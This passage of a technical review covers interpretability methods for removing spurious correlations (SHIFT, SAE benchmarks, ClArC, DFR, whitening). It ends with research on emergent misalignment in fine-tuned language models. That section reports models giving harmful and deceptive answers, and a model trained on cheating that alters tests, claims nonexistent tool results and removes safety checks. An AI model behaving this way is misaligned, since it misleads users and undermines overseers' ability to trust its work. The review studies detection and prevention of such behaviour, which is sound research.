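To interpret each of the 67 features, the researchers read the passages from The Pile that activated it most strongly and looked at which words became more or less likely when they removed it. They kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), but removed one that responded to words about women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". Many of the other features detected gendered pronouns or names. The researchers judged 55 features irrelevant to the task and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the ambiguous set with those features still at zero.

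Using other text makes this possible. Lee and colleagues' doctor neuron was ambiguous because every doctor in the training data was a man. A feature that responds to all the nurses in the ambiguous set is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be detecting either nurses or women. The Pile has many passages about women that do not mention nursing, which makes it possible to distinguish the two interpretations. SHIFT needs no further labelled examples, but it needs varied unlabelled text and a person who knows that "née" has no bearing on whether someone is a nurse.

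Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with several alternatives. One of these, concept bottleneck probing, trains a linear classifier only on how similar each biography's activations are to those of twenty chosen keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". They also planned to run SHIFT with neurons in place of SAE features, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Human raters gave the main features in the profession task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the main neurons.

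The two "skylines" in the table below use the balanced set's gender labels, instead of human judgement, to choose what to remove. One removes the 55 features that contribute most to gender accuracy, and the other removes the 55 neurons that contribute most. The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set with the correct professions. All figures are percentages on balanced data.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gender accuracy |
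|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 87.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 67.7 | 60.1 |
| SHIFT with neurons | abandoned | abandoned | abandoned |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 41.5 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 91.9 | 49.4 |

SHIFT brought the classifier most of the way to the oracle's performance, and retraining closed nearly all of the remaining gap. Judging from the reported figures, the edit alone raised average accuracy on female professors and male nurses from about 25% to 84.5%, but lowered it on the two familiar groups from about 99% to 92.5%.

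Retraining also tests how well the edit removed gender information. Gender predicts the label perfectly in the ambiguous set, so the retrained classifier would probably have picked up any easily readable gender signal left in the activations. Its gender accuracy fell to 52.0%, which suggests that little of that signal remained.

SHIFT matched the feature skyline on profession accuracy, and Marks and colleagues conclude that their judgements of the features were highly informative. People without gender labels did choose about as well as a procedure that had them. However, both selections took 55 features from the same 67, so they had to share at least 43, however good or bad the judgements were. The skyline is also not a true upper limit, because it may remove a feature that carries gender but also helps to identify the profession. That could explain why SHIFT had the higher worst-group accuracy,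 although the skyline's figure of 62.9% is doubtful because, with four groups of equal size, it is incompatible with the other two accuracies in its row.

A larger reservation is that the researchers knew the spurious feature was gender, and a person who expects a gender bias will easily recognise features for pronouns and first names. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog breeds, people rejected the faulty model only when they had a warning as well as the concept scores. SHIFT does not require this knowledge of the spurious feature, and Marks and colleagues present it as a method for signals that nobody has identified. A fair test would therefore ask people to judge a classifier's features without telling them which signal was spurious, or whether there was one.

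A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on gender could also swap "he" and "she" and change the first names in the biographies, then count how many of its answers change. This test doesn't require an SAE or new labels.

A later experiment suggests that editing the text might have corrected much of the classifier's gender bias. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) repeated the professor and nurse task and removed gender features from different parts of Pythia-70M. Profession accuracy was 59% with no edit, 88% when they used the SAEs for the embeddings and the first five layers, and 86% when they used only the SAE for the embeddings. Embeddings represent single tokens before the model has combined them, so most of the bias seems to have come from individual words, which a developer could delete.

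### Signals that the autoencoders miss

SHIFT can remove only what the SAEs represent as features. If the error term ε carries information about gender, that information stays in the model after the edit. The classifier could still use it even though ε accounts for only a small share of the variance, because a linear classifier can rely on a direction in which the activations vary only slightly.

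Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested what happens when the SAEs lack the necessary features. They cut each SAE from 32,768 features to 4,096 and applied SHIFT. Worst-group accuracy reached only 48.6%, and gender accuracy was still 68.2%. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy to only 57.1% and left gender accuracy nearly unchanged at 68.8%, so the classifier was still using a signal that the SAEs had not isolated.

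An SAE trained on general text tends to learn common concepts and miss rare ones. To specialise the SAEs, Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies as a search query to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text from The Pile, then trained the SAEs further on that text. Even the shortened SAEs then achieved a worst-group accuracy of 78.8%, or 88.5% after retraining.

The full-sized specialised SAEs did better still, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% before retraining, compared with 76.0% for general SAEs. The comparison is uneven, because the figures for general SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement, while Muhamed and colleagues used the balanced set's gender labels to choose features for the specialised SAEs. They also chose how many features to remove, from 1 to 200, by profession accuracy on separate development data. After retraining, the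 specialised SAEs reached 89.5% and the general SAEs 89.0%.

In the experiment with shortened SAEs, the researchers could tell that the edit had failed because they had gender labels and could measure gender accuracy. A developer facing an unknown spurious feature has no such labels, and the features in the circuit may all look sensible while the error term carries the spurious signal.

### Replacing the human judge

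Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT, mainly to measure the quality of SAEs. The reasoning is that a good SAE gives gender its own features, so that removing them leaves information about professions intact. They first rank the features by how much each contributes to the biased classifier's decision. When the classifier reads the SAE's output directly, the contribution of a feature is

I = (d · P)(a₁ − a₀),

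where d is the feature's direction, P holds the classifier's weights, and a₁ and a₀ are the feature's average strengths in the two classes. If d · P is 0.5 and the feature's average strength is 3 for nurses and 1 for professors, then I is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. A feature that is equally strong in both classes gets a score of zero.

A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then judges the features in place of a human. It receives the five passages that activate a feature most strongly and the words that the feature promotes, and rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to gender and to profession. The researchers remove highly ranked features that it rates as unrelated to profession. They compared its ratings with their own on 60 examples and adjusted the instructions where the two differed. After that, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for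 gender and 0.58 for profession. This agreement is moderate, and the values may be somewhat too high if they come from the examples used to adjust the instructions. The model also tended to miss relationships that the researchers saw, so it could mark a feature about nursing for removal.

The resulting score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

S = (A_edited − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base).

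Each A is an accuracy on balanced data. A score of 0 means the edit did not improve accuracy, and 1 means the edited classifier is as accurate as the oracle. On Marks and colleagues' results, SHIFT would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and concept bottleneck probing would score 0.69.

Karvonen and colleagues applied the method to a second pair of professions, architects and journalists, and to a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, with more than two billion weights. The table shows accuracy on balanced data before the edit and after the best edit with any of their SAEs.

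| Model and professions | Gender, before | Gender, after | Profession, before | Profession, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | 77% | 52% | 72% | 91% |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | 86% | 53% | 63% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor or nurse | 64% | 83% | 86% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect or journalist | 69% | 94% | 80% | 55% |

The improvement on Pythia-70M carries over to architects and journalists. The classifiers built on Gemma already relied mostly on profession, so they had less gender bias to remove. The researchers reversed the task for Gemma, removing profession features to make the classifiers better at predicting gender. The results show that SAEs can separate the two concepts in a larger model, but not that SHIFT can repair a strongly biased classifier built on one.

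The classifiers' reliance on gender also depended on the batch size used in training. When the researchers trained a classifier on Gemma with large batches, its gender accuracy was below 55%. They chose smaller batches so that the classifier would learn both gender and profession, giving them a gender signal to remove with the SAEs. This is another example of underspecification, since gender and profession fit the ambiguous set equally well and a minor training choice affects which one the classifier uses.

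TopK, a newer SAE design, allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once. With a single TopK SAE, the method raised profession accuracy on Pythia-70M to 90%, whereas the original approach needed sixteen SAEs to reach 88%.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version without a judge, which trains a probe to predict gender and removes the features that contribute most to the probe. SHIFT scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81. The version without a judge takes only seconds, so it is practical for comparing SAEs. But it requires someone to name the spurious feature and supply labels for it, and SHIFT was interesting for OOD prediction because it required neither.

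### Spurious correlation removal in SAEBench

The version without a judge became a standard test when *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) included it among eight measures of SAE quality, under the name spurious correlation removal (SCR). SCR uses Bias in Bios and a collection of Amazon reviews, in which the two signals are the product type and whether the review is favourable. The main results are for removing 20 features, which the researchers considered a practical number for a person to inspect.

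The researchers tested over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a small dictionary nested inside larger ones, had the best SCR scores, although they were slightly worse than other designs at reconstructing activations with few features. So an SAE that reconstructs activations well may not be the best at isolating a spurious feature. They also acknowledge that methods without SAEs do better on several of the benchmark's tasks.

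Later attempts to improve SAEs have had mixed results on SCR. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that brief additional training improved two other SAEBench measures but noticeably lowered SCR. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) made the direction that detects each feature align with the direction that represents it. Their SAEs had better SCR scores than ordinary ones at every level of sparsity on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B only when more than about 110 features were active at a time.

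Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight SAEs, each trained on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct. With 20 features removed from Pythia-70M, the combination scored 0.066 for professors and nurses, compared with 0.047 for one large SAE. On three other pairs of professions, it scored between 0.013 and 0.045. It was the best of the methods they compared, but for professors and nurses it recovered less than 7% of the possible improvement, while SHIFT recovered about 86% on the same model and professions. However, Marks and colleagues removed 55 features across many parts of the model, while Gadgil and colleagues removed 20 from a single layer and trained their SAEs on much less text. SHIFT's success on one classifier therefore does not mean that removing a few gender features will generally work.

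The score itself may also be unreliable. Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, ran the same SCR test five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). With 10 features removed, the score averaged 0.174, and two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.031 for the difference to mean much. With 500 features removed, the average was 0.351 and the necessary difference was 0.086.

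Noise is the smaller problem, since repeating the test reduces it. Chanin also tracked four SAEs during training, which ought to improve them. With 500 features removed, SCR scores fell as training went on, so an untrained SAE would score higher than a trained one. With 10 removed, scores fell for two of the four. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that their SHIFT scores rose on average during training, so the problem may depend on the SAEs and on the number of features removed.

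Chanin then tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could check directly how many of them each SAE had found. When the SCR test removed many features, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use SCR to evaluate SAEs. Some papers still do, including *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which studies models trained on their own output.

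These criticisms concern SCR as a way to rank SAEs, so they do not affect the improvement that Marks and colleagues measured directly on female professors and male nurses. They do make it harder to choose an SAE for this task, because the standard score may favour the wrong one and a developer with only ambiguous data cannot check the edited classifier on a balanced set.

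## Whether corrections based on explanations beat ordinary ones

Unlike SHIFT, many methods of correcting a classifier ignore its internal features and retrain it so that examples where the spurious feature is misleading count for more. If an explanation correctly identifies what a network relies on, a correction based on it should do better than these ordinary methods. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared three explanation-based methods with two ordinary ones and found that the explanation-based ones generally did better. Their figures support this for two of the three, but less clearly without accurate labels for the spurious feature.

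### Four groups in Waterbirds

Researchers judge both kinds of correction group by group, with each group combining a label with a value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four such groups. The table shows the size of each one in the training set, as reported in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026). The two classifiers' accuracies are invented.

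| Group | Training images | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,486 | 99% | 93% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70% | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 30% | 90% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,069 | 97% | 93% |
| Average over images | 4,795 | 96.6% | 92.8% |
| Average over groups | | 74.0% | 91.5% |

On new images in the same proportions, A's overall accuracy is almost four points higher than B's, although A gets 70% of the waterbirds on land wrong. These birds make up 1.2% of the images, so a classifier could misclassify all of them and still score 98.8%. B is far ahead on average group accuracy, which counts the four groups equally, and on worst-group accuracy, where it scores 90% and A scores 30%. Both measures require background labels for the test images.

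### Two ordinary corrections

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that a biased network has learned the right features along with the spurious ones, and that only its last layer weights them badly. It has three steps:

1. Label the group of each image in a set, preferably one kept out of the original training.
2. Keep the same number of images from every group. With the Waterbirds training set this would be 56 from each, or 224 in all.
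3. Retrain the last layer on these images and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

The background does not predict the bird in the balanced set, so the last layer gains nothing by relying on it.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) is Sagawa and colleagues' method for improving accuracy on the worst group. It trains every layer on all the images and gives each group g a weight q_g. Training minimises the weighted sum of the groups' losses, Σ q_g · L_g, and after each step the weights change according to

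q_g ← q_g · exp(η · L_g),

followed by rescaling so that they add up to 1. Suppose the four weights start at 0.25 and the losses, in the order of the table, are 0.1, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.1. With η set to 1, much larger than usual, one update raises the weight of waterbirds on land to 0.54. In ordinary training they would count for 1.2% of the loss.

This method can fail when a large network memorises the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. The training loss on those images falls to nearly zero, so the method stops increasing their weight, but the network still misclassifies new waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the method with a strong penalty on large weights in the network.

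### Class artefact compensation

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, developed class artefact compensation (ClArC) as a sequel to spectral relevance analysis, which clusters heatmaps to find artefacts. ClArC represents the artefact as a direction in a network's activations. The projective version, P-ClArC, removes that direction:

1. Within one class, separate the images that contain the artefact from those that do not.
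2. Choose a layer and find the direction v, of length 1, that distinguishes the activations of the two sets. Anders and colleagues trained a linear classifier and used its weights. A later version uses the difference between the average activations of the two sets.
3. After that layer, replace every activation a with a′ = a − v(v · a) + v(v · z), where z is the average activation of the images without the artefact.
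4. If necessary, retrain the layers that follow.

Every image then has the same value along v as an average clean image, so the later layers cannot use the artefact. The first step compares images within a single class because the artefact is correlated with the label. If most smiling faces have a watermark, a direction found by comparing across classes would mix watermarks with smiles.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for the smile and one for the watermark. An image has a = (3, 5), and clean images average z = (2, 1). If v is exactly the watermark direction, (0, 1), the edit gives (3, 1) and leaves the smile unchanged. If v is tilted to (0.6, 0.8) because it was estimated from too few examples, the edit gives about (0.7, 2.0), which removes most of the smile and leaves some of the watermark.

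A variant called RR-ClArC retrains the network with an extra penalty, λ(∇f · v)², instead of changing the activations directly. The gradient ∇f measures how quickly the output changes with the activations, so the penalty is large when a small step along v changes the output a lot.

In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which needs no direction, a generative model makes a small, realistic change to each image that flips the network's answer. If the change makes the watermark bolder but leaves the mouth as it was, a teacher labels the new picture "not smiling" and it is added to the training set. These pictures add examples to groups that had almost none.

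### Results on nine datasets

Delzer and Bender used five sources of images:

- Squares: the network judges whether a small square is dark or bright, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling: the network judges whether a celebrity is smiling, and the spurious feature is the opacity of an added watermark.
- CelebA Blond: the label is blond hair and the spurious feature is gender.
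- Camelyon17: the network looks for breast cancer in microscope images, and the spurious feature is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicles: the network judges the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the spurious feature is their size.

The first four datasets each have two versions, with 1,000 images per version for training and validation. In the symmetric version, two groups each have 1% of the images, or eight for training and two for validation. In the asymmetric version, only one group is that small. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with 7.8% of its 1,507 images in the smallest group.

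The researchers trained one network on each version and applied every method to that network. Before correction, the network for symmetric Camelyon17 scored 99.0% on validation images and 55.3% on a test set with groups of equal size. The table gives worst-group accuracies on test images, in per cent, when DFR, Group DRO and the two ClArC methods received the true group labels. The last row gives the means of the rows above.

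| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
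| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

The advantage of explanation-based methods comes from RR-ClArC and CFKD. P-ClArC did no better than Group DRO on this measure, although its average group accuracy was higher (75.2% vs. 71.3%). Delzer and Bender chose their models by average group accuracy and treat it as the main measure. CFKD also led in average group accuracy, with 84.1%, but on asymmetric Camelyon17 it left that average unchanged and lowered accuracy on the worst group.

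The design also disadvantaged the ordinary methods. DFR works best with images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare and reused training images. On most datasets the network already classified nearly all 32 of these correctly, so the last layer had almost no errors to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network had classified only 81.6% of them correctly beforehand, DFR had the best worst-group accuracy of any method. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it had to repair one that was already biased.

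CFKD, by contrast, had a well-informed teacher, a second network trained on a version of the data with equal groups as a substitute for a human expert. CFKD itself received no group labels. Its scores therefore show how well the method works with a reliable teacher, but they are little evidence of whether explanations are more useful than group labels. CFKD was the most successful method in the study, but Bender helped develop it, so the study is not an independent test of it. With only one network per dataset, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

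### Labels from heatmaps and the problem of tuning

Developers rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from spectral relevance analysis. They could not get usable labels on four of the nine datasets, including both versions of CelebA Blond. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to outline clusters by hand on plots of the heatmaps, even though they knew which feature to look for. In symmetric CelebA Smiling, they assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, but only 20% of those images had a bold watermark.

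On the five remaining datasets, RR-ClArC's mean worst-group accuracy fell from 57.8% with true labels to 48.4%, while Group DRO's fell from 51.2% to 48.7%. RR-ClArC therefore no longer beat Group DRO on the worst group, although its average group accuracy was still higher, at 75.8% compared with 70.2%.

The heatmaps revealed two patterns that Delzer and Bender had not planned. Some Camelyon17 images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and in the symmetric version these were all images of healthy tissue. The heatmaps for CelebA Blond tended to group by background colour. The researchers had no labels for either feature and did not test whether it caused errors. For predicting OOD behaviour, these patterns are more interesting than the ranking of methods, because a stress test designed around hospital or gender would have missed them.

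Tuning was the other obstacle. With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a setting can easily look best by luck. For P-ClArC on asymmetric CelebA Blond, editing after layer 1 scored best on the validation images, but editing after layer 6 scored best on the test images. RR-ClArC was especially sensitive to its settings, and those that suited one version of a dataset could fail on the other. On Follicles with heatmap labels, its validation scores had no meaningful relation to its test scores, and the chosen model had a lower average group accuracy than the uncorrected network. Group DRO reached 4.8% on the worst group of symmetric CelebA Smiling with true labels and 40.8% with the inaccurate ones, which is hard to explain except by luck in choosing the model.

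### Correcting without identifying the feature

Holstege and colleagues tried a correction that requires no knowledge of the spurious feature. They fitted a linear probe to the last-layer activations of a trained network. Such probes normally have a penalty on the squares of their weights, which favours directions in which the activations vary a lot. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 in the background direction and 1 in the bird direction. To change its score by 1 for a typical image, the probe needs a weight of 0.2 on the background or 1 on the bird. The squares of these weights are 0.04 and 1, so the penalty for using the background is 25 times smaller.

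Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. If λ_k is the original variance along direction k and v_k is the probe's weight after rescaling, the ordinary penalty is proportional to

Σ v_k² / λ_k,

and whitening replaces it with Σ v_k². The bird and the background then cost the same.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing, averaged over ten training runs. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but gave no significant gain on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature in MultiNLI is the presence of negation words, which are common in contradictions. Whitening assumes that the spurious features are the ones that vary most, but Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a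 high-variance feature, and that the model may need it for the task. A developer without group labels cannot check whether a new task is more like Waterbirds or MultiNLI.

Whitening can also improve the methods that use labels. It raised DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, so balancing the groups had not removed all of the probe's reliance on the background.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, took the opposite approach and identified the feature first. CLIP classifies an image by finding the text description that matches it best. The researchers trained SAEs on CLIP's activations, selected the SAE features that were more active on average when the spurious feature was present, and set them to zero. This requires labels for the spurious feature, but nobody has to interpret the SAE features.

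On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when the researchers accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups. On CelebA, where the model had to recognise gender and blond hair was the spurious feature, it rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, or to 86.7% with the same allowance for losses. The CelebA scores move in steps of about 0.56 points, which implies a worst group of 180 images, so the smaller gain amounts to six images. These are the best results from twelve layers and several SAEs, so they probably overstate how well the method works. Removing random features made almost no difference, so the choice of features did matter.

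The same method worked better against misleading text, such as the word "tiger" written on a photograph of something else. Joseph and colleagues could make as many labelled examples as they wanted by adding text to images. On one of three test sets, the method raised accuracy from 54% to 79%. An existing defence, which changes the text descriptions but not the image model, reached 83%, and the two together reached 88%.

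### What each method has to know beforehand

| Method | What it needs | When it fails or cannot run |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | Group labels for a small balanced set | A group has no examples, or too few |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training and validation images | A group has no examples, or the network memorises them |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | Labels for a named artefact | No class has examples both with and without it |
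| CFKD | A teacher who can label generated images | The teacher is wrong, or the images are unrealistic |
| SAE suppression in CLIP | Labels for the spurious feature | The SAE does not isolate that feature |
| SHIFT | A person's judgement of each SAE feature | The SAE misses the feature, or the person misjudges it |
| Whitening | Nothing about the spurious feature | The spurious feature does not vary much |

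A developer who has several dozen labelled images in every group should probably try DFR first. It is quick, has few settings to tune and did well on Follicles. With eight images per group, RR-ClArC is more promising if the labels are accurate, but two validation images are too few to choose its settings reliably. Collecting more examples of the rare groups may then be a better use of time than trying another method.

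Fewer methods work when a group has no examples. In the biographies Marks and colleagues used, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. DFR and Group DRO therefore have no examples of female professors or male nurses, and ClArC can't separate gender from profession because neither class includes both genders. The developer then needs a person to judge either features, as in SHIFT, or generated examples, as in CFKD.

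If nobody has identified a spurious feature, whitening is still easy enough to try. Clustering the heatmaps may also reveal a candidate, such as the black bar in Camelyon17. The developer can then label a few images for that feature and measure the errors directly.

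## Language models that misbehave outside their fine-tuning data

A language model writes free text in answer to any question, so a developer can't list all the ways it might be wrong, as they could for an image classifier that chooses from a fixed list of labels. Training a language model for one task can also change its answers to questions that nobody thought to check.

Developers often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model learned to write insecure code and also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment*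 (2026). Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain the effect as a spurious correlation. Every training answer contains insecure code, and every answer also fits a malicious author who hides the flaw. The model's answer y to a prompt x depends on which character, or persona p, it adopts:

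P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) · P(p | x).

Fine-tuning makes the malicious persona more likely for every prompt, including those unrelated to code. If this persona gives harmful answers 80% of the time and its probability rises from 0 to 0.25, one answer in five will be harmful. In support of this explanation, Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment when the requests said that the insecure code was for teaching, although the model still learned to write it.

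A held-out test on coding requests measures only how well the model learned to write insecure code. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, on four harmful datasets. They counted its harmful answers to held-out questions from the same domain as the training data and to general questions.

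| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, same domain | Harmful answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 51.6% | 4.0% |
| Bad medical advice | 51.7% | 19.8% |
| Bad legal advice | 22.7% | 25.3% |
| Bad security advice | 16.8% | 26.3% |

The models that gave harmful answers most often in their fine-tuning domain gave them least often on general questions. Four datasets with one training run each are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that the in-distribution (ID) score can be a poor guide to how often a model gives harmful answers outside that domain.

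A simple behavioural test does reveal the problem. Researchers ask the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and collect many answers to each. A second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A developer who is unsure about a dataset can fine-tune a model on a sample of it and ask these questions, so any method based on internals has to offer something beyond this test.

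However, the sample must be large enough. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was generally more severe in larger models. The models mastered the fine-tuning task before they became misaligned, and stopping early usually avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of task performance. A short trial run could therefore miss misalignment that would appear in the full run.

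### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) represent a character trait as a direction in a model's activations, which they call a persona vector. Kaczér and colleagues describe how to compute one for "evil". The model answers a set of questions twice, once with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question) telling it to be evil and once with a system prompt telling it to be helpful. A language model checks the answers, and the researchers keep only the questions for which both prompts had the intended effect. They then average the activations at one layer over the words of each answer. If h₊(q) and h₋(q) are these averages for question q under the evil and helpful prompts, the persona vector is

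e = (1/N) Σ h₊(q) − (1/N) Σ h₋(q).

Averaging over many questions cancels most of what is specific to each topic and leaves the difference between evil and helpful answers.

Chen and colleagues also use persona vectors to predict how fine-tuning on a dataset will change a model. They run the original model on the training answers and project its average activation onto the evil persona vector, e. In an invented example, evil answers average (4, 5) and helpful answers average (1, 1), so e is their difference, (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. If the training answers average (3, 4), their projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the model's own answers to the same prompts average (2, 1), their projection is 2. The training answers are 3 units further in the evil direction, which suggests that fine-tuning on them will make the model more evil.

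This advance prediction requires no fine-tuning, so it takes less compute than a trial run. But it covers only traits that someone has named beforehand, and the vectors for some of those are hard to find. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure failed for some traits, although researchers could recover a direction by transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned model.

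The direction also has to keep its meaning as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from early in the training of OLMo-3-7B and found that adding them to the finished model's activations still changed how strongly it expressed the trait. This shows that a direction can keep influencing behaviour as the model trains, but not that a dataset's projection onto it predicts the effect of training on that dataset.

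In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed forecast, predicting how aligned a model's answer to each test question would be after fine-tuning. They used activations recorded before fine-tuning, while the model read only the questions. A model's scores before and after fine-tuning also appeared to be positively correlated, so asking the original model the same questions might provide some of this information.

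Kaczér and colleagues tested another use of persona vectors: adding the evil vector e to the activations during fine-tuning. This already shifts the activations in that direction, so the training data push the weights that way less. On the four harmful datasets, this reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 96.6% on average. Mixing in 5% carefully chosen harmless examples reduced them by 94.3%, without adding anything to the activations. The vector also severely impaired reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. On mathematics problems, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with the evil vector added at the same strength as before, accuracy fell to 38%.

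### Persona features as an early warning

Persona vectors start from a trait that the researcher chooses. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, instead looked for whatever had changed inside GPT-4o. They had trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, and they used it in four steps:

1. Run the model before and after harmful fine-tuning on 44 test prompts, and record the average activation of every feature.
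2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activations increased most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it causes misalignment, and subtract it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether it restores alignment.
4. Interpret the strongest features by reading the texts that activate them most.

Ten features remained. The strongest, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm. The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones, but this result is less impressive because the researchers had used many of the same misaligned models to find the feature.

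Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. When only 5% of the answers were bad, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active, but the models still passed the behavioural test, with a misalignment score of 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The feature responds to a smaller share of bad data than it takes to produce misaligned answers on the 44 prompts. Each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment does not show the feature rising in a model that later became misaligned. Whether the feature's response counts as an early warning depends on whether the 5% models misbehaved in some way that the 44 prompts missed.

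A second experiment provides better evidence of hidden misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating on coding tasks, such as altering the tests meant to check the code. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest answers. In other tests, the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it did not have, remove safety checks and invent facts. The feature's higher activity was therefore a valid warning sign, but the researchers chose these tests because they suspected that cheating might lead to deception, not because of the feature.

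Measuring the feature also saves no work compared with testing behaviour, since it requires a fine-tuned model. A developer who has one can question it directly without training an SAE, so the feature is useful only if it reveals something that questioning does not.

Wang and colleagues found their features by using prompts already known to provoke misalignment. To imitate a developer without such prompts, they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that increased most, so a developer who read through them might have become suspicious. That suspicion is easier to imagine in hindsight, and without a behavioural test the developer could not tell which of the 100 features caused harm.

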